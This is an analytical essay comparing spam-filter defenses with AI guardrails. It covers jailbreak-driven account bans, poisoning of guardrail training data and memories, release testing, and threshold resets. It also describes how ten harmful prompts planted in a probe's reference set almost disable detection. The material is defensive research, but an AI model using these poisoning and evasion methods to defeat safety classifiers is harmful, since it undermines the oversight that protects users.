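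A verified sender can still be a spammer. In *Meng's White Paper on Sender Authentication Deployment*, Wong included a section advising spammers to publish SPF records, buy their own domains, reuse expired ones and try to fool reputation services. eWeek argued that spammers who authenticate their mail help defenders, since receivers can then identify and block them, but this holds only as long as the spammer keeps the same domain. A new domain has no sending history, so the provider has to decide how much to trust unknown senders. Mail from a hijacked account at a reputable company passes every authentication check and benefits from the company's good reputation.

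### Account scores and bans

An AI developer could keep a risk score for each account in the same way, but simply measuring the share of bad requests would work even less well than in email. A spammer needs recipients or a filter to treat some messages as good, whereas a chatbot user can write any number of harmless requests. Ten jailbreak attempts among 20 requests are half the total, but if a script adds 980 requests for recipes, they are only 1%.

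Counting attempts without dividing by total use would prevent this but would penalize busy customers. At the 0.38% refusal rate of Anthropic's earlier jailbreak defense, a company that sends 100,000 harmless requests a month would get 380 refusals. Developers could instead count only attempts that a person has confirmed and give more weight to the most dangerous ones.

Account bans have the same weakness as IP blocklists, because an attacker can open another account, buy one or hijack one with a good history. Verifying customers' identities would make this harder, but like email authentication, it would identify only the account's owner, not the current user's intentions. An attacker could also spread a search for jailbreaks across many accounts, making only a few attempts from each. Comparing requests across accounts, as SpamTracker compared sending patterns across domains, might reveal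 that the accounts are connected.

The subscription bombing suggests another risk, for the many companies that build public chatbots on a developer's model and send all their users' requests through one account. A competitor could submit jailbreaks to such a chatbot until the developer suspends the company. The developer could reduce this risk by asking for a separate, anonymous identifier for each end user, so that it can block one person without cutting off the rest. These points about scores and bans are inferred from the email record, not from attacks on AI services.

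### Guardrails that remember past attacks

Some guardrails store past attacks and compare each new request with them. In their 2026 review of such systems, Ming and colleagues point out that the guardrail has to encounter an attack before it can store it, and that it recognizes variants poorly. Blocklists similarly couldn't include a new IP address until it had sent spam. Guardrails that collect written rules, as LiSA does, have a related problem, because a truly new kind of attack matches none of their existing rules.

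The operator has to choose how closely a request must resemble a known jailbreak before the guardrail blocks it. If it blocks only near-copies, an attacker can get through by rewording the jailbreak. If it accepts looser matches, it will also block harmless requests that resemble an attack. Blocklist operators face the same choice when deciding whether to list a whole range of addresses because a few sent spam. Lewis and Sergeant accept listing the whole range if the operator discloses the practice, so that receivers can decide whether to reject mail from those addresses or only count the listing toward a score.

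An attacker could exploit loose matching to get harmless prompts blocked. Suppose thousands of people use the same long prompt to have a model review contracts. The attacker adds a short jailbreak to that prompt and submits it until the guardrail stores the whole text. Because most of the stored text is the ordinary contract prompt, the guardrail may block other people who use it. The altered printer file worked in much the same way. Storing only the harmful part would help, if the operator can isolate it.

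Sharing such memories between developers would speed up the response to new jailbreaks, but it would also spread any planted memory. If five developers import the same signature from a sixth, their agreement adds no evidence that it is valid. The antivirus cases make this a reasonable concern, but they involved files, and the 2026 work on stored attacks covers missed variants, not deliberate poisoning. A shared list of jailbreaks could follow Lewis and Sergeant's recommendations for email by recording a reason for each entry, setting an expiry date and providing a quick way to request removal.

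A planted example is also easier to remove from a memory than from a trained classifier. If an operator finds a planted entry in the memory, deleting it stops the false matches at once. A classifier trained on the same example needs a new version, which takes Sangfor most of a day.

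## Testing an update and resetting its threshold before release

Some poisoned messages will get past the limits on who can contribute to the training set. The operator can still catch them between training and release by testing training messages one at a time, testing the finished filter, and checking that its threshold still blocks the intended share of messages.

### Testing one message at a time

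Nelson and colleagues proposed a defense called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI) against their own dictionary attack. The operator trains a small filter twice, once with the suspect message and once without, and compares the two versions on messages with known labels. If the suspect message makes the filter clearly worse, the operator leaves it out of the training set.

The researchers drew 20 training messages and 50 validation messages at random from existing mail, half of it spam. They measured how many more validation messages the filter got wrong after learning the suspect message, averaged over five draws. They tested 120 ordinary spam messages and seven versions of the dictionary attack, with 15 repetitions of each. Every attack message reduced the number of correctly delivered legitimate messages by at least 6.8 on average, out of about 25. No ordinary spam message reduced it by more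 than 4.4. A cutoff between these numbers caught all the attack messages and rejected none of the ordinary spam.

The method is sensitive because the training set is small. Suppose a word appears in one of ten ham messages and none of ten spam messages. A single attack message containing the word raises its raw score from 0 to 0.48. With 5,000 messages of each kind, and the word still in a tenth of the ham and none of the spam, the same attack message raises the score to only 0.002. An operator who tested messages one at a time against the full training set would see almost no effect from each, even if a hundred together did serious damage.

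RONI could not tell focused attack messages from ordinary spam, because its validation messages come from mail that has already arrived and a focused attack targets a future email. For example, if the attack messages name a rival bidder that none of the 50 validation messages mentions, training on them hardly changes the filter's accuracy on the validation set.

In a larger test in 2010, which used 100 training and 100 validation messages per draw, RONI again rejected every dictionary attack message. It rejected only 7% of focused attack messages when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target email's words, and 25% when the attacker knew them all. Even with RONI in place, an attacker who knew every word kept 79% of the targeted emails out of the inbox.

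The same test also rejected about 3% of ordinary mail. This did little harm to the resulting filter, which correctly classified 95% of ham instead of 97%, and 87% of spam instead of 80%. A more serious concern is that RONI may reject the first examples of a new kind of spam, the ones the operator most needs to add to the training data, because they differ from the mail the filter was trained on.

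### Larger models and other kinds of data

RONI made training about a hundred times slower in the 2010 test, even for a filter that only counts words. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) describes the method as sample-inefficient because it needs many training runs to learn a little about each example. Sangfor's system generates about 4,000 examples per round and takes six hours to train a new version. Testing each example with its own full training run would take about 24,000 hours, or nearly three years, on the same equipment.

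An operator could save time by testing all the variants of one submitted jailbreak together. In the rapid response experiment that used 18 poisoned submissions, this would reduce the number of tests from 3,000 to 900. But each submission produced only about three training examples, which might be too few to have a visible effect on their own.

RONI has also done poorly outside email. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018) tested defenses for models that predict a number rather than a category. RONI did not protect these models consistently, and their error was 18% higher with it than with no defense.

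*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) applied RONI to federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model on their own data. The task was to recognize handwritten digits, and the validation set had 10,000 examples spread evenly across all the digits. RONI rejected every participant except an honest one whose data showed the digit 1. Those rejected included honest participants whose data did not resemble the validation set. A spam filter could make the same mistake with a user whose mail is in a language missing from the validation messages.

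One defense against the focused attack is to measure how each training example changes the filter's verdict on the target alone. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) tested this approach as tRONI, a targeted version of RONI. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) points out that the defender has to know the target. A company that expects bids could test its filter on last year's bids, but a provider with millions of users can't guess which email someone wants to suppress. An attacker who knows roughly where the cutoff lies can also make each message less harmful and send more of them.

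### Testing the whole update

Testing the finished filter takes one round per update instead of one per message. Bursztein recommends two such tests based on experience at Google, but does not present them as Gmail's own release procedure.

The operator collects a trusted test set of attacks and normal content, and releases a new classifier only if it labels them accurately. This catches a broad loss of accuracy, whether the cause is poisoning or an accidental error. It misses any loss of accuracy on messages unlike those in the set, which is also why RONI misses focused attacks.

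The test set has to be separate from the stream that supplies the training data. Kaspersky's tests on DeepQuarantine showed that a poisoned model's mistakes can be counted as correct when the test data comes from the same stream. According to *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), trusted data can be expensive or even impossible to collect, and a defense that relies on it is especially vulnerable if an attacker gets poisoned examples past the people who check it. The paper also notes that a defender with enough trusted data could train on that alone. This wouldn't work for long in a spam filter, because the trusted data would not include newer spam.

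The labels need to be unusually accurate too. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025), which describes how one vendor updates a commercial guardrail, warns that the error rate among prompts labeled harmless must be lower than the false positive rate the vendor will accept. If 1% of the test prompts labeled harmless are really attacks, a perfect guardrail will appear to have a 1% false positive rate, and the vendor can't tell whether it has met a target of 0.1%.

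In a side-by-side run, the operator runs the new classifier on live traffic alongside the old one but acts only on the old one's verdicts. Bursztein calls this a dark launch. The comparison needs no labels and can reveal changes on topics that nobody thought to put in a test set. It can't show which of two conflicting verdicts is right, so people have to review a sample of the differences. It also misses a backdoor if the attacker doesn't use the trigger until after release.

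Bursztein mentions two alternatives. The operator can let the new classifier decide for a small share of the traffic, which shows how users react but exposes those users to its mistakes. The operator can also run it on stored traffic, which is safer but leaves out anything new.

The vendor in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* combines these tests. Staff first run a new version on a curated set of prompts and review where its verdicts differ from the current version's. They correct systematic errors, then run the new version beside the current one in production. They check how the false positive rate, the share of attacks caught and the share of all prompts flagged have changed, then gradually move customers to the new version. If customers don't allow access to their prompts, staff use synthetic or previously captured ones, which may not cover the subject an attacker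 has chosen.

This process takes several days to weeks, while Sangfor can have a retrained model ready within a day. In the meantime, the vendor releases signatures, which are fixed rules that match known attack text. Staff can scan all stored prompts with a new signature and inspect every changed verdict, so its effect is easier to predict than a retrained model's.

### A guardrail poisoned on one subject

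Both tests can miss a narrow attack if the operator looks only at totals. In the earlier example, the guardrail blocks 98% of legal queries, which make up one query in 200. Suppose it blocks 0.5% of other harmless queries, and also blocked 0.5% of legal queries before the attack.

| Test on harmless prompts | Blocked before the attack | Blocked after the attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 prompts drawn at random from traffic | 5 | 10 |
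| 20 prompts on each of 50 subjects, including law | 5 | 25, of which about 20 are on law |
| Side-by-side run on a million prompts | 5,000 | 9,900, of which 4,900 are on law |

An operator could easily attribute the increase in the first row to chance. The second test uses the same number of prompts but makes the problem obvious if someone looks at the results for each subject. Twenty prompts would also be enough to detect a weaker attack. An attack that blocked 47% of biology questions, the lowest rate among the five subjects Huang and colleagues targeted, would block about nine of the 20.

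The operator still has to choose the right subjects for the test set. Huang and colleagues also poisoned a guardrail so that it blocked every programming task in a benchmark but none of the general chat queries they tested. A test set of ordinary conversations, however large, would not reveal that attack. Other attacks target prompts with a particular format or company name, which can appear in any subject.

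A side-by-side run helps here because the operator doesn't have to choose categories in advance. Software can collect the prompts that only the new version blocks and group them by topic, format and the names they mention. In the example, legal queries would make up most of the new refusals. A rarer topic would be harder to spot. If one query in 100,000 concerned the target, a million prompts would contain about ten such queries, and routine changes from retraining could hide them.

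### Resetting thresholds on a poisoned filter

Poisoning can raise a filter's scores without changing their order much. If it added 0.2 to every score, the operator could raise the threshold by 0.2 and get the old verdicts back. Nelson and colleagues based their second defense, the dynamic threshold, on this idea. They trained SpamBayes on half of the training set, scored the other half, and used those scores to choose new thresholds. For each possible threshold t, they calculated

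g(t) = spam below t / (spam below t + ham above t).

They set the threshold between ham and unsure where g is 0.05, and the threshold between unsure and spam where g is 0.95. At the upper threshold, 19 spam messages score below it for every ham message that scores above it. They also tried g values of 0.10 and 0.90.

During dictionary attacks, the new thresholds kept all ham out of the spam folder and marked only a moderate amount of it as unsure. However, they marked almost all spam as unsure, even at a poisoning rate of 1%. Users would have had to sort that spam by hand, so the filter would have saved them little work.

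This is probably because a dictionary attack doesn't raise all scores equally. Most spam already scores close to 1 and can't go much higher, but ham scores can rise until the two groups overlap. A new threshold can correct a general shift in scores but can't separate messages that the filter no longer ranks correctly.

### When the threshold no longer fits

An update can also leave the ranking intact but make the old threshold wrong. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this for probes, small classifiers that use a language model's internal activity as input instead of the text. When a developer replaces the language model, the probe and its threshold stay the same but the activity they depend on changes.

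Shire and Kim set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then switched to another public version of the model. In 18 tests covering 16 updates, the false positive rate at least doubled in ten and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, updating Mistral-7B from its base version to the one trained to follow instructions raised the rate from 1.01% to 15.12%.

The probe's ranking accuracy hardly changed. Its AUROC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, fell from 0.917 to 0.911, and no test showed a larger change.

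A simple case shows how both results can be true. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the mean flags 1% of them. Adding 1.3 standard deviations to the score of every prompt, harmful or harmless, doesn't change how the prompts rank, but the old threshold now flags about 15% of the harmless ones. In the real updates, the spread of the scores often changed as well as the average.

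When the false positive rate rose, the probes also caught more harmful prompts, so the change would have hurt users more than it hurt security. The test in which the rate fell is more worrying. After an update from one instruction-following version of Mistral-7B to the next, the share of harmful prompts flagged dropped from 73.8% to 36.5%. This drop would be easy to miss, because users wouldn't complain about fewer false alarms and AUROC fell by less than 0.005.

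A better check is to run stored harmless prompts through the new model and count how many the old threshold flags. Shire and Kim tried this on 156 combinations of an update and a layer of the model. The check identified 94% of the cases in which the false positive rate had at least doubled or halved, and cleared 89% of the others. A check based on AUROC identified only 2% of those large changes.

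If the rate has changed, the operator can use the same prompts to set a new threshold. In all nine tests where Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 stored prompts, the average false positive rate returned to within 2% of its target. Resetting the threshold does not always restore detection. In the worst case, the probe flagged 71.3% of harmful prompts before the update and 62.6% after the reset.

These results come from open models with up to 9 billion parameters, and from updates to the model the probe reads, not to the guardrail. But retraining a classifier also changes its scores. In *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, Berlin (2026) proposes converting every version's scores to a fixed scale. A score of 0.3 would always mean that 1% of harmless inputs score that high or higher, and 0.5 would mean that 0.1% do. Customers could then keep their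 thresholds through an upgrade, whereas OpenAI warns users of its moderation model that they may need to recalibrate.

Berlin's conversion was tested on a public set of credit card transactions. With a target false positive rate of 0.1%, the actual rate on new data was 0.1005%. The test used one fraud detector and no attacker, so it shows that the scale can be accurate, but not how accurate it stays after a poisoned update.

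Berlin also calculates how many harmless examples a reset needs. To measure a false positive rate p to within a fraction r of its value, with about 95% confidence, an operator needs roughly

n = 4 / (r² × p).

| Target false positive rate | Within 50% | Within 25% | Within 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1,600 | 6,400 | 40,000 |
| 0.1% | 16,000 | 64,000 | 400,000 |
| 0.01% | 160,000 | 640,000 | 4 million |

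With 1,000 prompts and a target of 1%, the margin is about 63% of the target, so the true rate after a single reset could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 1.6%. Shire and Kim got closer to the target because they averaged over 200 random divisions of their data. An operator resets the threshold only once per update, so has no other results to average.

### Ten prompts that disable a guardrail

An attacker can also poison the stored reference prompts. To flag 1% of 1,000 prompts, the reset puts the threshold at the tenth-highest score. Shire and Kim replaced some of the harmless prompts with the harmful ones that the probe scored highest. These took the top places and raised the threshold.

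| Harmful prompts among the 1,000 | Where the new threshold falls | Harmful prompts flagged afterward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | At the tenth-highest harmless score | 35% to 72% |
| 5 | At about the fifth-highest harmless score | At least 10 percentage points fewer in four of nine tests |
| 10 | Above every harmless score | 0.6% to 1.7% |

Ten prompts were enough to disable the guardrail almost completely. The probe had learned nothing false and still ranked prompts as well as before. The operator would also see hardly any false positives and might take this to mean the update had gone well.

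The attacker's poisoned prompts must make up a share of the reference set equal to the target false positive rate. A larger set requires more poisoned prompts but not a larger share. A stricter target makes the attack easier because the required share is smaller. With a target of 0.1%, ten poisoned prompts would be enough for a reference set of 10,000. Shire and Kim tested only sets of 1,000 prompts, but the rest follows from how the reset chooses the threshold.

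Shire and Kim assumed that the attacker could write to the stored reference set and did not show that anyone could. An attacker may not need that access if the operator takes the reference set from live traffic. Shire and Kim also tested a reset that chooses the threshold so that the guardrail flags the same share of unlabeled traffic as before the update, when 1% of that traffic was harmful. When the harmful share rose to 5% after the update, the guardrail flagged only 21% to 32% of harmful prompts, and when it rose to 25%, only 4% to 7%. In principle, attackers could cause this by sending many harmful prompts while the operator is collecting the new reference set.

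The best protection is a reference set of harmless prompts that outsiders can't change. The operator should also test the new threshold on prompts known to be harmful, since they can't tell from the false positive rate alone that the guardrail has stopped working. Even ten such prompts would probably be enough to expose a guardrail that flags fewer than 2% of attacks.

Each category of harm needs its own test to catch a narrower loss of detection. In another experiment, Shire and Kim gave the attacker control of the model update. In three of five attempts, the attacker reduced detection of one of three targeted categories without triggering the AUROC check or a check based on the scores of harmless prompts. Testing the update on a secret set of 47 to 99 harmful prompts per category exposed all three of those attempts. The researchers designed this test after seeing the attack and did not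 let the attacker adapt to it, so the result probably overstates how well the test would work in practice.

### Going back to an earlier version

Some bad updates will pass every test. Microsoft's email services have had several, though the reports mention no attacker:

- CyberTalk (2021) quotes Microsoft as saying that it had reverted a change that sent incoming mail to the junk folder and was reprocessing the misplaced messages.
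- BleepingComputer's *Microsoft disables bad spam rule flagging all sent emails as junk* describes a rule change that affected outgoing mail worldwide until Microsoft disabled it.
- A Microsoft notice in AppRiver's *Users' outbound Exchange Online email messages may be incorrectly flagged as spam* (2024) blames a recent change to the model that filters outgoing mail.
- Windows Central's *Microsoft's Exchange Online quarantines legitimate emails mistakenly flagged as phishing* reports that changing criteria for suspicious links had caused legitimate mail to be quarantined since February 5, 2026.

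The first two cases are evidence that a large provider uses rollback. In the first, Microsoft still had to deal with the mail it had already misplaced, because restoring the old version fixes only future verdicts. A guardrail operator has fewer ways to repair past mistakes. A user who was wrongly refused can ask again, but the operator can't take back a harmful answer that someone has already read.

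To return to an earlier version quickly, the operator needs a complete copy of it, including its threshold and, for a probe, the language model it was built for. The vendor in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* never modifies a released version. It installs each new one beside the old one, so it can return a customer to the old version without rebuilding anything.

Rollback also restores the old version's weaknesses. If the withdrawn update had taught the guardrail to block a new jailbreak, that jailbreak will work again. Signatures can block its known wording while the operator prepares a clean update, but they won't catch variants as well as a trained classifier would.

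A slow attack may affect several versions before anyone notices. If an operator releases an update every week and the poisoning began six weeks ago, going back one version won't remove it. The operator needs training records to find the last clean version, or to retrain without the poisoned examples. For each example, the records should show its source, its label, who or what assigned the label, and which versions were trained on it. If the operator expands submissions into synthetic variants, the records should also link every variant to the original submission. Otherwise, the operator could delete 18 poisoned jailbreaks and leave about 60 training examples made from them.

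Guardrail operators already keep some of this information. The vendor's database stores the origin, labels and scores of each prompt under one identifier, and Sangfor keeps its training examples from earlier rounds. Neither reports having used these records to remove poisoned data, so there is better evidence for restoring an old version than for repairing a poisoned one. Privacy may also limit the records. The vendor stores customers' prompts only with their permission, so it can't later search the other prompts for poison.

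## Why email filtering kept working and which of its advantages guardrails lack

Spammers have spent more than twenty years evading filters, casting false votes and stealing good reputations, yet filters still stop nearly all spam. Guardrail operators can copy some of email's advantages, such as layered defenses, but others depend on how spam makes money and who reads it.

### How well mail filters do now

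In May 2026 the testing organization Virus Bulletin sent 97,781 spam messages, 1,177 legitimate emails and 53 newsletters through email security products over 16 days. *VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026) reports that nine of the ten full products with published results caught between 99.4% and 99.99% of the spam and blocked none of the legitimate emails. The tenth, Rspamd Premium, caught 93%. The open-source version of Rspamd caught 68% and blocked 3.3% of the legitimate emails.

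These results may make the industry look better than it is, because the makers of half the products chose to keep their results private. Gmail and Microsoft's filter are not among the products with published results. The sample of legitimate mail is also too small to measure rare mistakes. A product that wrongly blocks one legitimate email in 400 would have about a 5% chance of letting all 1,177 in the sample through.

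Google reports in *Email that keeps your private information safe* that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, including nearly 10 million spam emails a minute. If Gmail missed 0.1%, about 14 million spam emails a day would get through, an average of one about every six months for each of the 2.5 billion users mentioned by Wen (2024) in *Email scams surge over the holiday*. But a provider can count only the spam it finds out about, so a message that fools both the filter and the recipient counts as legitimate mail. The 99.9% figure also leaves out false positives.

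Microsoft publishes both kinds of error. Campus Technology's *Email Security Transparency Dashboard Added to Office 365 Defender* (2025) gives the company's miss rate for malicious email as 0.003% and its rate of wrongly blocking clean email as 0.001%. How good the miss rate is depends heavily on whether it is a share of all mail or only of malicious mail. If 1% of all mail is malicious and 0.003% of all mail is malicious and gets through, the filter misses 0.3% of malicious messages.

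Comparisons between companies depend on who makes them. Microsoft (2026) found that its Defender product missed 59% fewer high-severity threats than the best rival gateway it evaluated. Proofpoint, a competitor, found that 27.1% of the threats it blocked had got past Microsoft. Both can be true, because Proofpoint's figure leaves out anything that Microsoft caught and Proofpoint missed. Microsoft later detected some of the threats Proofpoint had blocked, after a median of 41.7 minutes.

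Definitions also change from one report to the next. An earlier Microsoft benchmark considered whether a product removed a threat shortly after delivery, while the 2026 one counts every threat not detected before delivery as missed. The 2026 report also credits Defender with 96% of the malicious mail caught after delivery. That figure appears to be Defender's share of all such removals, with add-on products making the rest, so it leaves out malicious mail that nobody removed.

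### Why attackers have to beat several layers

Gmail's early defenses combined handwritten rules, learned rules, clustering, sender reputation and sender authentication. Taylor and colleagues wrote that many of these gave overlapping protection. By 2018, according to Bursztein, Gmail combined its reputation system with a large linear classifier and a deep neural network. The linear classifier adds up a weight for each feature of a message, while the neural network can also learn how features interact. A spammer who pads a message with good words may lower its spam score in the linear classifier, but the padding doesn't improve the sender's reputation and may not get the message past the neural network.

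Suppose each of three layers misses 10% of spam and any one of them can block a message. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.1% of spam gets past all three. But if 1% of spam uses a trick that defeats every layer, the overall miss rate rises to about 1.1%, and catching more of the other spam can't bring it below 1%. False positives also add up across layers. If each layer blocks a different 0.1% of legitimate mail, together they block 0.3%.

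Răileanu and Luca describe spam that comes close to such a trick. One phishing message came from a Microsoft 365 business account that an attacker had probably hijacked. It passed every authentication check, and its short text asked the recipient to process a purchase order. The malicious link was inside an attached Word document. The sender's reputation and the text also looked good, so a filter had to open the attachment and judge the link to catch the message.

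Layers can also share a weakness in their training data. Taylor and colleagues wrote that Gmail's reputation scores and its learned rules both relied heavily on user reports. Enough false "not spam" votes could therefore weaken both.

### Why no single defense gets the credit

An experiment from spring 2008 gives a rare outside view of how several mail systems handled the same spam. Researchers infiltrated Storm, a network of infected computers, and had it send spam to their own test accounts as well as its usual targets. They estimated that only 24% of its pharmacy advertisements reached a mail server. About one in 15,000 of those sent to the test accounts reached a Gmail inbox, one in 58,000 reached a Yahoo inbox, and none reached a Hotmail inbox.

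The providers got these results in different ways. Hotmail refused most of the spam when the infected computers tried to deliver it, while Gmail accepted a significant part and filtered it later. The researchers also found that most mail domains accepted less spam from a computer once it was on a blocklist. They could not tell how much of this was due to the blocklist, because filters might have learned to recognize the spam's text in the meantime.

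Google's figures for individual improvements are also hard to interpret. Google (2023) reported that replacing the component that turns email text into numbers raised the spam detection rate by 38% and cut the false positive rate by 19.4%. Wen said a new language model blocked 20% more spam. These gains are very unlikely to cover all the spam sent to Gmail. If Gmail blocked 99.9% of it after a 20% improvement, it would have blocked only about 83% before. They more likely apply to a smaller group of messages, such as those that other layers had let through.

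It is harder still to credit any one defense with stopping poisoning. Spammers have attacked Gmail's classifier with false votes, but Google has not published how well the filter would have worked without its defenses against those votes. Gmail's high block rate is evidence that the whole system works under attack, but an operator who copied only one part could not expect the same result.

### Who reports the mistakes

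Most people who receive spam want the filter to work, so mail providers get many reports, most of them honest. Hijacked accounts and careless clicks produce some false reports, but providers can compare these with the honest majority. Providers can also process far more reports than they used to. Wen wrote that Gmail's new language model processes 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day.

Guardrail operators lack this supply for false negatives, because the attacker is often the only person who sees a successful jailbreak. Operators have to find most of these failures themselves or pay outsiders to do it. For false positives, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) includes a plan to collect feedback from users.

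Guardrails are more like email filters when the user and the attacker are different people. Sangfor's customers, for example, report what its guardrail misses. When a web page contains hidden instructions for someone's AI assistant, the user is the victim and would want to report the attack, but may never notice it.

### What one success is worth

Spam pays only in bulk. In the Storm experiment, the researchers redirected links in some of the spam to harmless copies of the advertised sites. Nearly 350 million pharmacy emails led to 28 attempted purchases, one for every 12 million emails. At an average of almost $100 each, the sales would have brought in $2,732 in 26 days. Hiring someone else to send that much spam would have cost more than $25,000, so the researchers suspected that Storm's owners were advertising the pharmacy themselves.

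The experiment covered only about 1.5% of the Storm network. The researchers estimated that the network's pharmacy spam could bring in $3.5 million a year, though they warned against generalizing from so few sales. The figures still show why a partial block hurts a spammer. If a better filter halves the number of messages reaching inboxes, the spammer loses about half the income but has to send just as many emails.

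Sending in bulk also gives the defender more data. A campaign of 350 million emails will reach many spam traps and many people willing to report it. A filter that misses the first thousand copies can still learn to block the rest.

This advantage is greatest against ordinary advertising spam, because some email attacks don't need volume. The fake purchase order could succeed with a single victim. Storm's other campaigns succeeded more often per email than its pharmacy spam, and one that tried to infect computers succeeded about once per 265,000 emails.

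Someone who wants a chatbot's help with a weapon doesn't need to reach many people, as a spammer does, so blocking most such requests does not remove the reason to try. But a single answer will not usually be enough. Anthropic wrote, after consulting biosecurity experts, that most of the ways AI could contribute to chemical, biological and similar weapons involve repeated help over a long time. Anthropic therefore concentrates its protections on universal jailbreaks, prompting strategies that reliably get past both the model's own refusals and its guardrails.

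If a guardrail blocks 99% of attempts whatever their wording, an attacker who needs 50 useful answers has to send about 5,000 requests. The thousands of refusals give the operator plenty of chances to notice. With a jailbreak that works nine times in ten, the attacker needs only about 56 requests. A partial block is therefore useful until someone finds a reliable jailbreak, which they can then share with others.

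Other misuse has economics more like those of spam. A criminal who uses a chatbot to write thousands of scam messages loses money when a guardrail blocks half of them. An operator has less reason to worry about occasionally missing a scam message than about missing a conversation on biological weapons.

### Who can judge an answer

Most people can recognize an advertisement they didn't ask for, but judging whether an answer would help someone build a weapon can take technical knowledge. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes Anthropic's earlier jailbreak defense, the grader was given a list of topics that a full answer should cover and had to check whether an answer covered enough of them, used technical terms correctly and gave concrete steps. An incomplete answer could still count if it made significant progress.

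A guardrail operator who needs labels for such answers can't rely on ordinary users' votes. Experts are expensive, and a list of topics can be wrong or incomplete. Other categories are much easier to label, since most people can recognize a threat or a racial insult.

Email can also be hard to judge. Microsoft reports that security analysts who used its AI tool to sort reported phishing emails improved the accuracy of their verdicts by 77%. Microsoft is describing its own product, but the figure suggests that even professionals often misjudge suspicious mail. The purchase order, for example, was hard to judge because its sender and text gave the recipient little evidence.

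### Which conversations the operator may keep

A spam report in Gmail comes with a copy of the message. A developer has to search stored conversations to find a jailbreak that nobody reported, and privacy rules may limit what it stores and for how long.

Anthropic wrote in 2025 that its monitoring of past conversations was subject to retention and privacy constraints. The update log of its Responsible Scaling Policy shows that these limits still mattered in April 2026, when the company completed an internal report on how new data retention policies could improve its safeguards.

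If a developer deletes conversations after 30 days and discovers a jailbreak 45 days after its first use, the developer can no longer find the earliest cases, identify the users involved or check whether any cases entered a training set with the wrong label. Keeping conversations longer would help with all three but would expose more private conversations if someone stole the data. Mail providers also face privacy limits, but they usually keep a user's mail because the user wants it kept.

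### What guardrail operators can do

Guardrail operators have some advantages over mail providers. They control the accounts that send requests, whereas a mail provider must accept messages from strangers on other companies' servers. Anthropic can exempt organizations from some of its classifiers after checking their legitimacy, security and history of following its rules, and can turn the classifiers back on if it suspects misuse. A vetted biology laboratory can then work with fewer false refusals without the guardrail being loosened for everyone. Attackers can still hijack a vetted account, as spammers hijack trusted mail accounts.

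A guardrail can also compare a request with the resulting answer. Anthropic's earlier defense used separate classifiers for requests and answers, so an attacker could use code words that made an answer look innocent by itself. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes replacing the two classifiers with one that judges the answer in the context of the request. The single classifier worked better, and human testers found only one universal jailbreak against it, which took them 100 hours.

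The operator can review conversations again later with slower, more accurate models, which can use far more computing power because no user is waiting for the result. In 2024 Anthropic planned to have a lightweight model scan conversations and a stronger one analyze anything suspicious. Mail providers also recheck messages later and, unlike a chatbot operator, can often remove a harmful one before anyone reads it.

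Strong language models can also replace some human labelers. Ming and colleagues used GPT-5 and two other large models to write training data for Sangfor's guardrail, which has only 1.7 billion parameters. For each kind of threat, the system writes instructions for checking labels, such as how to tell gambling advice from an academic discussion of gambling. It stores these instructions for later rounds.

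This advantage is no longer unique to guardrails. In November 2025 Microsoft introduced an AI system that grades emails submitted for review, which reduces the company's reliance on human graders. Strong labelers partly make up for guardrails' lack of honest user reports, but mail providers can have both strong labelers and honest reports.

### Freezing a guardrail or updating it quickly

Researchers who favor fast updates argue that attackers change too quickly for slower updates to keep up. Taylor and colleagues wrote that effective learning methods for email "must be online," meaning they learn continuously as mail arrives. Peng and colleagues made a similar case for guardrails in *Rapid Response*. Ming and colleagues describe frozen guardrails as always a step behind. Before Sangfor automated its updates, its staff could handle only three or four new threats a month. The automated system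 closed 14 in two months.

Ming and colleagues also found that their updated guardrail did better on six new threats than frozen guardrails with up to 9 billion parameters. The frozen ones had not been trained on data made for those threats, so the comparison shows the value of new training data, but not whether the updates would be safe if someone tried to poison them.

Nobody cited here argues for freezing guardrails as a general rule. Huang and colleagues come closest, writing that developers must harden new security mechanisms before deploying them because the mechanisms can otherwise create new weaknesses. *Persona Guardrail* also keeps live traffic from changing the active policy automatically. Neither rules out frequent updates.

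There is still a reasonable case for freezing a guardrail between audited releases. Staff have time to inspect the training data, test each subject separately and reset the threshold. Customers get stable behavior, and an attacker can't change the guardrail before the next release. However, known jailbreaks keep working longer. The table assumes that the operator discovers one new jailbreak a week, at random times, and fixes it in the next release.

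| Time between releases | Average wait for a fix | Known jailbreaks still working at any time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90 days | 45 days | 6.4 |
| 14 days | 7 days | 1 |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 0.07 |

Freezing alone does not remove poison. If the operator trains a quarterly release on three months of live traffic, the attacker may control the same share of the data as with daily updates. The benefit comes from the audit, and if the audit misses the poison, the damage could last until the next release unless the operator notices it and restores an earlier version.

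Operators can rely on signatures and account suspensions while they prepare an audited release. In 2024, Anthropic also planned to adjust the model's instructions if it could not immediately fix a jailbreak in the classifier.

An operator can also choose how quickly to update separately from whose data to train on. Anthropic aims to strengthen its classifiers against a new jailbreak within days to weeks, depending on its severity, and the jailbreaks it knew of by early 2026 had come from bounty hunters and other outside testers. An operator who relies on known contributors can update quickly without letting every anonymous user add to the training set. But it will be slower to learn about jailbreaks that attackers use and never report.
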